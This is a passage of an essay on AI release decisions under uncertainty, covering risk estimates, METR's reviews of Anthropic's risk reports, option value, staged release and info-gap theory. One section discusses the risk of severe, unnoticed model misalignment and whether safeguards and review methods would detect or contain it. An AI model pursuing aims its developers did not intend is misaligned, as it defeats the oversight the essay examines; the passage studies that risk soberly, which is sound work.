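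The best reply is that most decisions about a particular release require estimates of how many people attempt an attack, how often filters fail or how quickly staff notice a fault, rather than a probability of extinction. Companies can gather records on all of these. Forecasters' misses on AI benchmarks show that they can be wrong about such things, but also that people can discover the errors.

Refusing to use a catastrophe estimate also affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that make sense across a range of estimates and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The first condition resembles robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that is good enough under many assumptions. The second rules out any precaution that is justified only if the danger is real, such as holding back a valuable model for six months. A government that rejects all such precautions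 is in effect treating the risk as close to zero.

A wide range of estimates does no harm if the best action is the same across the whole range. In the invented case, full release is the better choice at any chance of a fault from 0.1% to 5%. But estimates as far apart as those of the concerned and sceptical groups would fall on either side of the 10% break-even point, and averaging them wouldn't show which group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right that nobody should put an extinction probability into a formula and simply act on the result, but that doesn't justify banning probabilities from preparedness policy.

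### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Among current practices, company risk reports come closest to estimating risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, into a series of claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

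This has the structure of a quantitative model but uses imprecise words instead of numbers. If "very unlikely" means a 1% to 10% chance that misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that safeguards would contain it, then the chance that misalignment exists and safeguards fail to contain it is between 0.25% and 4.5%. Readers at opposite ends of that range could both call the risk low but want very different policies.

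In October, three METR researchers checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

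That last doubt is the most serious. Suppose, using invented figures because METR gave none of this kind, that a company's process would produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still think there is a 14% chance after reading the report. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

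METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on the danger that AI speeds up its own development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". By November, METR had much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from other developers.

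An estimate can also be wrong because it assumes protection that is partly missing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after finding that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that company claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even a few months ahead. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own view. Supporters of risk estimates can accept all of this. METR could challenge Anthropic's "very low" rating because Anthropic had committed to it and given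 its reasons.

### Scenarios and underwriters

None of these methods can estimate the risk of a danger that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on history gives the last two groups a probability of zero. They propose "dark speculation", in which a team writes scenarios describing previously unimagined catastrophes so that underwriters can estimate their risk.

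The mathematics comes from insurance. Insurers model catastrophes as arriving at random at some average rate, each causing a random loss. The expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters think a scenario would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, it adds $200 million to the expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues find that, under reasonable assumptions about the cost of the work, this process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone.

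They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. Adding detail to a vivid story tends to make it seem more likely, even though each detail makes that exact story less likely. A separate team is better placed to resist this effect. They also expect the process to raise some new fears and calm others, because a scenario that sounds alarming in outline may look implausible once someone has to spell out each step.

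They model this on an exercise that the US government runs under its terrorism insurance program. The government gave insurers a street corner in Atlanta, the size of a car bomb, the amount of radioactive caesium inside it, and the wind speed and direction, and asked what they would lose. An insurer can answer by counting the buildings and workers it covers inside the affected area.

The insurers had to estimate the loss if the bomb went off, which depends on severity and exposure, but they didn't have to estimate how likely the bomb was. Dark speculation also requires underwriters to estimate that probability, and for a new kind of AI disaster they would have little more evidence than the forecasters did. Detailed scenarios may therefore be most useful for showing how much a failure could affect, which a developer can reduce without knowing how likely the failure is.

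## The case for keeping options open

A developer who can't estimate the probability of a fault may still be able to find out whether there is one by studying the model for longer or releasing it to a few people first. The findings are useful only if the developer can still change its decision, so an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights, removes the opportunity to use later information. Economists have a way of calculating what that opportunity is worth.

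### Forests, roads and factories

The calculation comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect the decision to go ahead with a project. In the simplest version of the problem, a landowner can preserve a piece of land or develop it in each of two periods, and development is permanent. By the second period, the landowner will know more about what each use is worth, but can act on that information only if the land is still undeveloped.

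In the same year, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then pick the plan with the best total. Henry proved that planners who do this take irreversible steps too often, even if they have no dislike of risk. In *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher admitted that he and generations of other analysts had also used averages this way.

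Irreversibility makes a project less attractive, but the benefits may still be large enough to justify it. Arrow and Fisher made this point at the time, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) repeated it in *Quasi-Option Value* in reply to a critic.

Dixit and Pindyck applied the same thinking to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In an invented example, a factory costs 1,000 to build and makes one unit a year forever. The unit sells for 100 this year, and next year the price will move permanently to either 150 or 50, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth 1,100, so building now yields an average profit of 100. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price has risen, and will then make 650. After adjusting for the 50% chance that it never builds and for the year's delay, waiting is worth about 295 today.

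Fisher showed that the environmental and business versions are mathematically equivalent. In both, option value is the value of deciding after learning minus the value of committing now. For a choice between two actions A and B, that is

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. On the left of the minus sign, the decision-maker learns how things stand and then picks the better action. On the right, they pick whichever action looks better on average and live with it. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns something can always ignore it. For the factory, it is 295 − 100, or 195.

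### When an option is worth something

An option has value only if committing now would close off something the decision-maker can't easily get back, information that could change the decision is on its way, and the decision-maker will have the power to act on it. Fisher points out that the right to postpone a project and the information that arrives in the meantime are each worthless without the other.

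Where the conditions hold, more uncertainty makes an option more valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) shows this with a model of firms deciding when to adopt AI. Suppose that next year's AI costs 100 to install and is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110 to a firm. Waiting to find out is worth 5 on average. If the AI will instead be worth either 50 or 150, waiting is worth 25. The AI's average value is the same in both cases, but a firm that waits can get the larger gain and avoid the larger loss.

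The need for information is easy to overlook because a pause feels cautious whatever people do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a developer that must keep the monthly chance of losing control of its AI below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. In the main scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further protection. Safety research using all of the developer's compute would take about 17 of the 30 available months to bring the danger down. If the research were half as productive as assumed, no schedule could satisfy both limits. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan's figure comes from fitting the paper's model to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

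A developer may also lack the power to act. Tewari repeats a warning from management research that deciding in stages doesn't by itself create a real option. The firm also needs a credible right to take the later action, a limit on what it can lose before then, and a real decision to make at the end. For example, a developer that plans a staged release has no real option to delay full access if it has already promised its largest customers that access by a fixed date.

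### Solving the numerical case

In the invented case, let p be the chance that the model has a fault. Suppose the developer releases the model to everyone but can withdraw it later. Period one is then worth 100 − 1,000p on average. In period two, the developer withdraws the model if it is faulty and keeps it running if it is sound, which is worth 100(1 − p) on average. The total is 200 − 1,100p.

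Releasing to a tenth of users first is worth 10 − 100p in period one and the same 100(1 − p) in period two, for a total of 110 − 200p. The two totals are equal when p is 10%. The developer does better by releasing to everyone at once if p is lower, and by starting with a tenth of users if p is higher.

Now suppose the developer can't reverse the full release, for example because it has published the weights. It still discovers the fault but can't stop the harm, which continues in period two, so the total falls to 200 − 2,000p. Starting with a release a tenth the size, on machines the developer controls, is now better whenever p is above 5%.

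A developer that doesn't release anything in period one gets no new information, so it has to make its second decision using its initial probability, p. The expected value of that decision is 100 − 1,000p if p is below 10%, and zero otherwise.

| Chance of a fault | Full release, can withdraw | Full release, cannot withdraw | A tenth first | No release in period one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 178 | 160 | 106 | 80 |
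| 8% | 112 | 40 | 94 | 20 |
| 20% | −20 | −200 | 70 | 0 |
| 60% | −460 | −1,000 | −10 | 0 |

When p is 8%, the right choice depends entirely on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. Not releasing it at all is best only when p is above 55%.

A staged plan that starts at a tenth of users and then expands to everyone, whatever the developer finds, is worth 110 − 1,100p. The right to withdraw adds 900p. Most of this, 810p, comes from not expanding a faulty model, and only 90p comes from taking it away from the tenth who already have it. With a full release, the right to withdraw also adds 900p, but all of it depends on cutting off existing users, and it's much easier for a company to turn away new ones.

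If a tenth of users is too few to reveal the fault and the developer expands anyway, the plan is worth 110 − 1,100p, the same as when the developer learns of the fault but can't act on it.

### What the developer still has to estimate

Valuing an option requires a probability, p. The right to withdraw is worth 9 if p is 1% and 180 if p is 20%. A trader can use a share's past price movements to price an option on it, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models. Option theory therefore can't replace risk estimates for valuing flexibility, and a precise-looking option value could easily be based on a guess.

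The developer needs to know much less to choose what to do. If it can withdraw the model, it needs to know only whether p is below 10%, between 10% and 55%, or above 55%. Starting with a tenth is the best choice whether p is estimated at 15% or 50%, and also at 6% if full release means publishing the weights.

The break-even probabilities also depend on the estimated harms and benefits. If a fault did twice as much harm, the break-even between full and staged release would fall from 10% to 5%. A developer that uses break-evens can work with a less precise probability of failure, but it still has to estimate how bad a failure would be and how much good the model does. It also has to assume that waiting won't let a rival take the same step first.

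### Building in the ability to stop

A less demanding use of the idea is to make sure that stopping will be possible, without calculating what that is worth. In the invented case, if the ability to withdraw a full release costs 1 to build, it is worth building whenever p is above about 0.11%. Almost everyone in the debate could agree to build it, including people who think the model is probably fine.

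Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes precaution of this kind as paying a premium to stay flexible while new information comes in. A frontier developer might do this by hosting the model rather than publishing its weights, writing contracts that allow it to withdraw the model at short notice, and keeping an older model running so that customers have a fallback.

Customers can lower the premium by building systems that let them swap one AI model for another. Tewari's model includes the share of later AI progress that a firm can use without rebuilding its systems, and this share is higher if the firm can swap easily. Tewari focuses on upgrades, but the same design should also make it easier to leave a faulty model. A hospital whose software works with several models can switch in a day, and a developer that knows this will find it easier to withdraw a faulty one.

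These measures still require a little judgement about the future. Someone has to believe that a fault is more than a negligible possibility, that it will be discovered, and that withdrawing the model will still help by then. Withdrawal would do little, for example, against an attacker who already has what they need.

### Learning by waiting

Whether a developer should wait or start with a small release depends on how people learn about harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn simply as time passes. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and the more capable it is by then, the more damage it does. If a disaster happens, each sector that has switched has some chance of being unable to switch back.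 Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one.

When a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good, a sector should switch if

gain per year > chance of disaster per year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

If sectors could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero and each would switch as soon as the new technology was better. Because sectors might be unable to switch back, those with the least potential for damage should switch first, and the others should follow as disaster comes to seem less likely.

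To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and an even chance that a sector will be stuck with the new technology. Under those assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

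A better technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage is large, for two reasons. The potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of their value. In sectors where the potential damage is small, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman arrived at the 20% by taking a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubling it to allow for lesser disasters. Their timetable therefore depends on the kind of number that experts disagree about most. The case for moving gradually is more robust, since it requires only some chance of a disaster, some chance of being unable to reverse course, and something to learn in the meantime.

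In the model, private firms switch to the new technology too early because each bears only part of the damage it might cause. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the sectors with the most potential for harm until a set date, and the model always has some rule of this kind that improves on having none. The regulator has to identify those sectors, which requires judging severity and exposure more than how likely harm is.

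### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using the technology. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of potential use that actually occurs. If a tenth of potential users adopt a harmful technology, they have a one-in-ten chance of discovering the harm in that period.

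Gans finds that when adoption is reversible, a planner should adopt the technology fully or not at all. With the benefits and harms of the invented case, full release is best until p reaches about 18%. When p is between 10% and about 18%, the planner expects a loss in period one but accepts it to find out whether the technology is safe.

When adoption can't be reversed, limited release becomes attractive. On the same figures, the planner should release to everyone if p is below about 5%, to half of users if it is 10%, and to nobody if it is above about 12%. A planner who puts p at 11% would reject the technology if there were nothing to learn from it. But because the planner can learn only from use, waiting has no option value, and the planner should release the technology to about 45% of users.

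Gans also puts Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption into the same simple model. Under that assumption, there is no reason to adopt early to learn, and irreversibility again favors delay. The two papers therefore disagree mostly about where the evidence comes from.

Fisher and Hanemann recognized this problem in 1985. An oil company can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling some wells, but biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down. They thought the forest was the more typical case, but said that each decision has to be examined individually. They also asked how much development is needed to get the information.

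Both kinds of learning apply to frontier AI. OpenAI discovered without a public release that Astra could break into well-defended software. Such tests support waiting, because the developer can learn what it needs before anyone outside has the model. But Gans points out that laboratory work can miss the effects of people changing their behavior, as when students lose motivation because AI makes their work harder to assess. Nobody can observe that effect until students use the model.

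The best release plan also depends on how much use it takes to reveal a fault. In the invented case, releasing to a tenth of users is enough to be certain whether there is one. If p is 15% and adoption is reversible, starting with a tenth is worth 80, compared with 35 for full release. On Gans's assumption, full release is still worth 35, but starting with a tenth loses 5 on average, because finding no fault among so few users isn't reassuring enough to justify expanding. If it took half of users to be certain, the smallest useful release would be so risky that the developer should hold the model back once p passed 25%, rather than 55%. A developer planning a staged release should therefore be able to name the faults that each stage is large enough to reveal. For example, a trial with 10,000 users will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one user in a million.

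Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting with learning by use, and add a regulator who doesn't know what the firm is learning in private. They find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. This result holds however the firm learns, and even if the firm cares too little about harm to others. The regulator doesn't have to predict what the firm will discover, but still needs a starting belief about whether the technology is dangerous in order to set the cap.

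### Waiting to regulate

Legislators can use the same theory as a reason not to pass AI laws. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a real option too, because they can act now or wait to use their authority until they know where the problems are. The benefits of a new rule should therefore outweigh the flexibility it gives up as well as its immediate costs. Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave the US public unprotected, because the country already has more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

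Much of this is right. Nobody gets back the money companies spend complying with a bad rule, or the products they abandon because of it. Gans cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. If a rule keeps a sound model off the market for a year, its users also lose that year's benefits for good.

But the government's option has to meet the same conditions as anyone else's. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term. They also want governments to start gathering better information and building the authority to act, so that they can regulate competently if they have to. They assume that building this capacity will take years, according to the Institute for Law & AI's summary of the essay. A government that does nothing until the danger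 is obvious may then have no usable option. The powers Rinehart mentions partly answer this objection, but recalls and court cases mostly come after something has gone wrong.

### Whether a rule or a deployment is harder to undo

The case for waiting to regulate depends on rules being harder to undo than the deployments they would restrict. The best-known argument against that assumption is David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies to AI. People can't foresee a technology's harms early on, and by the time they can see them, they depend on the technology and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that delay can lead to far greater losses than early action when AI is closely connected to other systems, because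 one failure sets off others. Losses from early safeguards more often add up without setting off further losses. Neither argument shows that early rules always lead to smaller losses, since many AI products have few such connections.

The invented case gives a rough comparison. Suppose a regulator requires every developer to start with a tenth of users. If the model is sound, users lose 90 in benefit, and the regulator can lift the rule after one period. If there is no rule and the developer publishes the weights of a faulty model, the result is 1,710 worse than it would have been under the rule, and no later rule can repair it.

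Regulators don't always lift rules when they should, and each extra period of needless restriction adds another loss of 90. But a faulty model with public weights does a net 900 of harm in each extra period, so the mistaken deployment is still ten times as harmful when neither mistake gets corrected.

At first, a developer can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, while a legislature may take months to repeal a law. Rinehart's argument is strongest here, especially for products whose worst likely harms are mild. It weakens as hospitals and banks build the model into their work. It fails for published weights, because a developer can't recall files that thousands of people have already copied, whereas a legislature can set a law to expire.

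Someone who values keeping options open could oppose a detailed AI statute today and still support a temporary limit on irreversible releases. The limit would keep both choices open, because the government could drop it and the developer could publish later. Voluntary limits are even easier to drop, as Anthropic showed when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, so the greater worry with them is that a company will drop them too soon.

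## The case for info-gap robustness

A developer who uses option theory still has to know roughly how likely a fault is. With info-gap decision theory, the developer instead works out how wrong its best estimate could be before each decision stopped being good enough, and prefers the decision that stays good enough under the largest error.

Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion in Israel first developed info-gap theory in engineering. *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) gives an overview and lists later uses, from monetary policy to the protection of endangered species. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to make a reliable decision. Ben-Haim counts it as Knightian uncertainty because nobody has a probability distribution for it.

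### How the method works

An info-gap analysis has three parts. The first is a model that gives the outcome of each decision for any value of the unknown quantity. The second is the minimum acceptable outcome. The third is a family of nested sets around the best estimate of the unknown quantity, which represents the uncertainty.

Each set contains every value within a distance α of the estimate. When α is zero, the set contains only the estimate. Larger values of α give larger sets, each containing all the smaller ones, and there is no largest set. Suppose the best estimate of some harm is 20 and α measures the fractional error. The set for α = 0.5 runs from 10 to 30, and the set for α = 3 covers everything up to 80. The analyst doesn't say which set contains the true value, or how likely any of them is to contain it.

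The robustness of a decision is the largest α for which the worst outcome in the set still meets the minimum. In symbols,

robustness of q = max { α : R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α) }

where q is the decision, u is the unknown quantity, U(α) is the set of values within α of the estimate, R is the outcome and r is the minimum. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, proved that robustness falls as the minimum rises. Someone who demands more from a decision can tolerate less error in the estimate behind it.

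### Full release or a tenth of users

This example uses only the first period of the invented case and assumes nobody knows how much harm the model would do if everyone had it. The developer's best estimate is 20, a 2% chance of a fault multiplied by a harm of 1,000. Releasing the model to a share e of users still brings a benefit of 100e, and the harm is now e times the unknown amount. If the estimate is wrong by a fraction α, the unknown amount could be as high as 20(1 + α).

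Suppose the developer can accept any outcome no worse than −150. Full release meets this minimum as long as 100 − 20(1 + α) is at least −150, which holds for α up to 11.5. Release to a tenth of users meets it as long as 10 − 2(1 + α) is at least −150, which holds for α up to 79, when the true harm per full exposure is 80 times the estimate.

If the developer needs an outcome of at least +5, perhaps to cover its costs, full release tolerates an error of 3.75 and the small release only 1.5, so the ranking reverses.

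| Minimum outcome | Full release | A tenth of users | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| −150 | 11.5 | 79 | Any error |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | Any error |
| +5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | Never meets it |

On a graph of robustness against the minimum, the lines for the two releases cross at a minimum of zero, where both have a robustness of 4. At that error, the harm per full exposure is 100, which cancels the benefit at any scale. Ben-Haim proves that, for linear models like this one, the lines cross when the option that looks better on the best estimate is also more sensitive to error. Full release looks better here, at 80 against 8, but each unit of α reduces its net benefit by 20 rather than 2.

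The last column of the table is a problem for anyone who hopes to justify a staged release by its robustness. Not releasing the model gives an outcome of zero however harmful the model is, so it is the most robust choice whenever the minimum acceptable outcome, r, is zero or below. The robustness of any release is 4 − r/(20e), so smaller releases are always more robust when r is negative, and larger ones when r is positive. A release to a tenth of users is therefore never the most robust choice unless something else rules out the extremes.

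The developer could rule them out by adding a second requirement. Suppose it requires an outcome of at least 8 if the estimate is right and no worse than −150 if the estimate is wrong. It then has to release to at least a tenth of users, and releasing to exactly a tenth is the most robust choice. A one-period calculation also leaves out what the developer would learn from a small release, which was the main reason for starting small in the two-period case.

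### Choosing the minimum

Ben-Haim calls a choice between a familiar option and a more promising but less certain one an "innovation dilemma". *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) gives the example of new immunization programs, which may have side effects that nobody has seen yet. The choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. If the familiar option reliably meets the need, there is no reason to gamble on the new one, but if it can't, the new one is the only hope. Ben-Haim calls this strategy "robust satisficing", after the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough outcome. In a talk in *Info-Gap Theory* (2025), Ben-Haim still describes the resolution of the dilemma as "never unambiguous".

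The decision now depends on the choice of minimum, as it depended before on the probability of a fault. Someone who wants full release can argue for a minimum of +5, and someone who opposes it for −150, without either having to mention the chance of a fault.

This is some progress, because how much loss is tolerable is partly a question of values. A legislature or the public can reasonably have a say in that, whereas a vote can't settle how likely a fault is. People who disagree about the odds may still agree on a loss that nobody should risk. But a developer and the public will often want different minimums, because the developer collects much of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. A developer that will go bankrupt without +5 is right, by its own standards, to prefer full release, but its neighbours have no reason to accept +5 as the minimum.

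When catastrophe is possible, a high minimum has another defect because every outcome below it counts equally as failure. If the harm turns out to be 1,000, full release ends at −900 and the small release at −90. Both miss a target of +5, so the calculation gives the small release no credit for losing 810 less. A preparedness policy using this method would have to set its minimum at the largest tolerable loss rather than at a commercial target.

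Ben-Haim also allows people to revise the minimum after seeing the results. Lowering it from +5 to −5 raises the small release's tolerance from 1.5 to 6.5, but full release's only from 3.75 to 4.25. A developer might well want to know this before deciding what minimum to insist on. But a company could also easily choose a minimum that supports the launch it has already planned, so a regulator would want the minimum in writing before anyone calculated the results.

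Ben-Haim pairs robustness with "opportuneness", the smallest error in the estimate that would make some windfall possible. Full release could reach a windfall outcome of 95 if the harm were 5 rather than 20, an error of 0.75, but a release to a tenth could never reach it. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. If the minimum acceptable outcome is zero, the two releases tie, and opportuneness would favor full release even though it loses ten times as much if the harm is worse than expected. For a model that might be dangerous, the size of the loss should probably break the tie instead.

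### Maximin and the charge of local robustness

The oldest formal rule for acting without probabilities is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The decision-maker finds the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. If the harm in the example can't exceed 1,000, the worst outcomes are −900 for full release, −90 for a tenth of users and zero for no release, so a decision-maker using maximin would choose no release. Strict use of the rule would block almost any new technology that could do net harm, however unlikely the harm.

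Info-gap theory's most persistent critic, Moshe Sniedovich of the University of Melbourne, argues that it is maximin under another name. Sniedovich began a campaign in 2006 to contain the theory's spread in Australia, where ecologists were adopting it, and calls it a "voodoo decision theory" on the website *Info-Gap Decision Theory Campaign*. The technical argument is more careful than that label and rests on how the method works, which is that the analyst checks the worst value in the set for each α and then looks for the largest α that passes. Engineers have used the same calculation since the 1960s, under the name "radius of stability", to find the smallest disturbance that makes a system fail.

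Ben-Haim replies that anyone using maximin has to know the worst case, which is usually the least reliable part of what they know, whereas an info-gap user only has to know how much error a decision can tolerate. The two rules can also lead to different choices. If the harm is at most 1,000 and the required minimum is +5, a maximin user would choose the small release over the full one. A robust satisficer would choose the full release, because it meets the minimum for any harm up to 95, while the small release meets it only up to 50.

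Sniedovich is right that info-gap robustness is mathematically a form of maximin. Suppose someone chooses both a decision and an α, and the pair scores α if every value in the set meets the minimum and zero otherwise. Maximizing the worst-case score then gives the info-gap answer. Info-gap does differ from the narrower version of maximin that Ben-Haim compares it with, which is applied directly to the outcomes over their whole range. Whether the theory is new hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

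Sniedovich's other, more damaging charge is that the method is unsuited to severe uncertainty, the condition for which Ben-Haim recommends it. The calculation starts at the best estimate, works outwards and stops at the first failure. Nothing beyond that point, in what Sniedovich calls "No Man's Land", affects the result. Yet under severe uncertainty the truth may lie far from the estimate. Sniedovich's *Review # 27* (2011) describes the method as a robustness analysis "in the vicinity of a wild guess". In *Fooled by local robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) told ecologists that such models were "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty.

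An example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a developer estimates that a medical model makes 20 serious errors in every 10,000 answers. One plan is to have doctors check its advice. Doctors stay alert if errors are common, and their alertness hardly matters if errors are very rare. The plan fails only between 60 and 65 errors, when doctors have stopped checking but the errors still do serious harm. The other plan is to give the model directly to patients with a warning, which fails above 70 errors. The first plan has a robustness of 2 and the second has a robustness of 2.5, so an info-gap user would choose the warning, even though checking by doctors works as a plan at almost every error rate.

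*Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) restates for risk analysts the criticism that info-gap robustness is local. Ben-Haim replied in the same journal issue that the method isn't inherently local because its nested sets grow without limit. If the robustness is small, the user should be confident only near the estimate, but if it is large, confidence extends over a wide range.

This works when the robustness is large. In the example, a release to a tenth of users meets the −150 minimum for any harm up to 1,600, which is more than even a faulty model would cause. But the developer knows that 1,600 is enough only because it has separate information about how much harm a fault would cause. Without such information, it cannot tell whether a tolerance of 79 is large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk, the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe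 was more than 160 times the sceptical group's. A plan that tolerates an 80-fold error in the sceptics' figure would still fail if the concerned group were right.

Ben-Haim accepts that deciding whether a robustness is large is "a judgment that the analyst must make". That judgement is about how wrong the estimate might be, which is close to the question the method was meant to avoid. His reply also doesn't deal with cases like the medical model, in which the method misses a wide region of success because of a narrow band of failure near the estimate. Sniedovich's criticism defeats the claim that info-gap theory handles severe uncertainty by itself, but it is still useful to know how much error a decision can tolerate.

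### Which estimate, and which errors

In a 2011 draft that Sniedovich quotes at length in *Review # 27*, the philosopher Jan Sprenger objected that the method depends on one estimate from one model. If the model is biased, the analysis starts from a bad estimate. Sprenger added that the way an analyst measures error is also likely to affect the answer, and that users of the method often don't discuss this choice.

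Both objections apply to a simple safety decision. Suppose a developer can implement only one of two safeguards, one that eliminates harm from accidents and one that eliminates harm from misuse. Its best estimates of these harms are 10 for accidents and 20 for misuse, and it can tolerate total harm of 100. If it prevents misuse, harm from accidents can reach ten times its estimate before exceeding the limit, a robustness of 9. If it prevents accidents, harm from misuse can reach only five times its estimate, a robustness of 4. Preventing misuse therefore looks more robust. But swapping the two estimates would reverse the recommendation, and few people would claim to know such figures within a factor of two.

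Suppose the developer keeps its estimates but decides that the one for accidents is three times as uncertain. The accident harm can then reach 10(1 + 3α), and the robustness of preventing misuse falls from 9 to 3. Preventing accidents now looks better, only because the developer changed its opinion of which estimate to trust less.

Ben-Haim partly concedes this. For linear models with several unknowns, the proof that the more robust option is also more likely to succeed holds only if the nested sets capture enough about how each quantity varies. Ben-Haim points out that this requires much less than a full probability distribution, but a developer who can't say which of its two estimates is more reliable lacks even that information.

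*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the method and named four concerns. Sniedovich had already raised two of them, that the method is local and that it is sensitive to the initial estimate. The other two were that the measurement of error is arbitrary and that users bring in ideas of plausibility ad hoc. A user who dismisses errors above some size as too implausible to worry about is again judging likelihood, which Hayes and colleagues consider incompatible with the theory's premise. Hayes had made this point more gently in a 2011 report, which Sniedovich quotes in *Second Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion of Info-Gap*, writing that analysts who choose the method to avoid specifying probabilities "may be disappointed" to find that they have to specify plausibility instead.

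Their review also found that ecologists applied the method almost entirely to uncertain numbers and typically ignored the possibility that the model had the wrong form. This may be the most important criticism for frontier AI. The release example assumes that a tenth of the users do a tenth of the harm. If all the harm instead comes from one skilled attacker who gets access under either plan, full release still tolerates an error of 11.5 at a minimum of −150. The small release now has a benefit of 10 against all the harm, so its tolerance drops from 79 to 7 and it becomes the less robust choice. Widening the sets around the estimate of 20, however far, would not have revealed this.

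Ben-Haim's general defence is that every such method has to start from some model, and that refusing to use fallible models would mean never acting. That is fair, but it is a reason to try several models, which is roughly what Sprenger came to recommend. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, argues that a precautionary conclusion holds across models with different structures. Where only one model exists, Sprenger looks for robustness within it and illustrates this with info-gap theory.

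In 1987, a team of scientists used expert probabilities to compare ways of saving the Sumatran rhino, including moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. Captive breeding had the highest expected value, and policymakers adopted it "with disastrous consequences". Sprenger explains that a small captive population is especially vulnerable to chance misfortunes, so underestimating their probability could greatly inflate the plan's expected value. A later team replaced the expected-value calculation with an info-gap analysis of the same options. The failure of captive breeding illustrates why someone might want to know how much the top-ranked option depends on one uncertain estimate, though one bad result doesn't prove that the original choice was unreasonable.

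A developer could follow Sprenger's advice by calculating robustness under both assumptions about misuse. At a minimum of −150, shrinking the release would make the decision far more robust if harm grows with the number of users, but less robust if all the harm comes from one attacker who gains access anyway. Checking who the users are would help in both cases.

### Robustness and the chance of success

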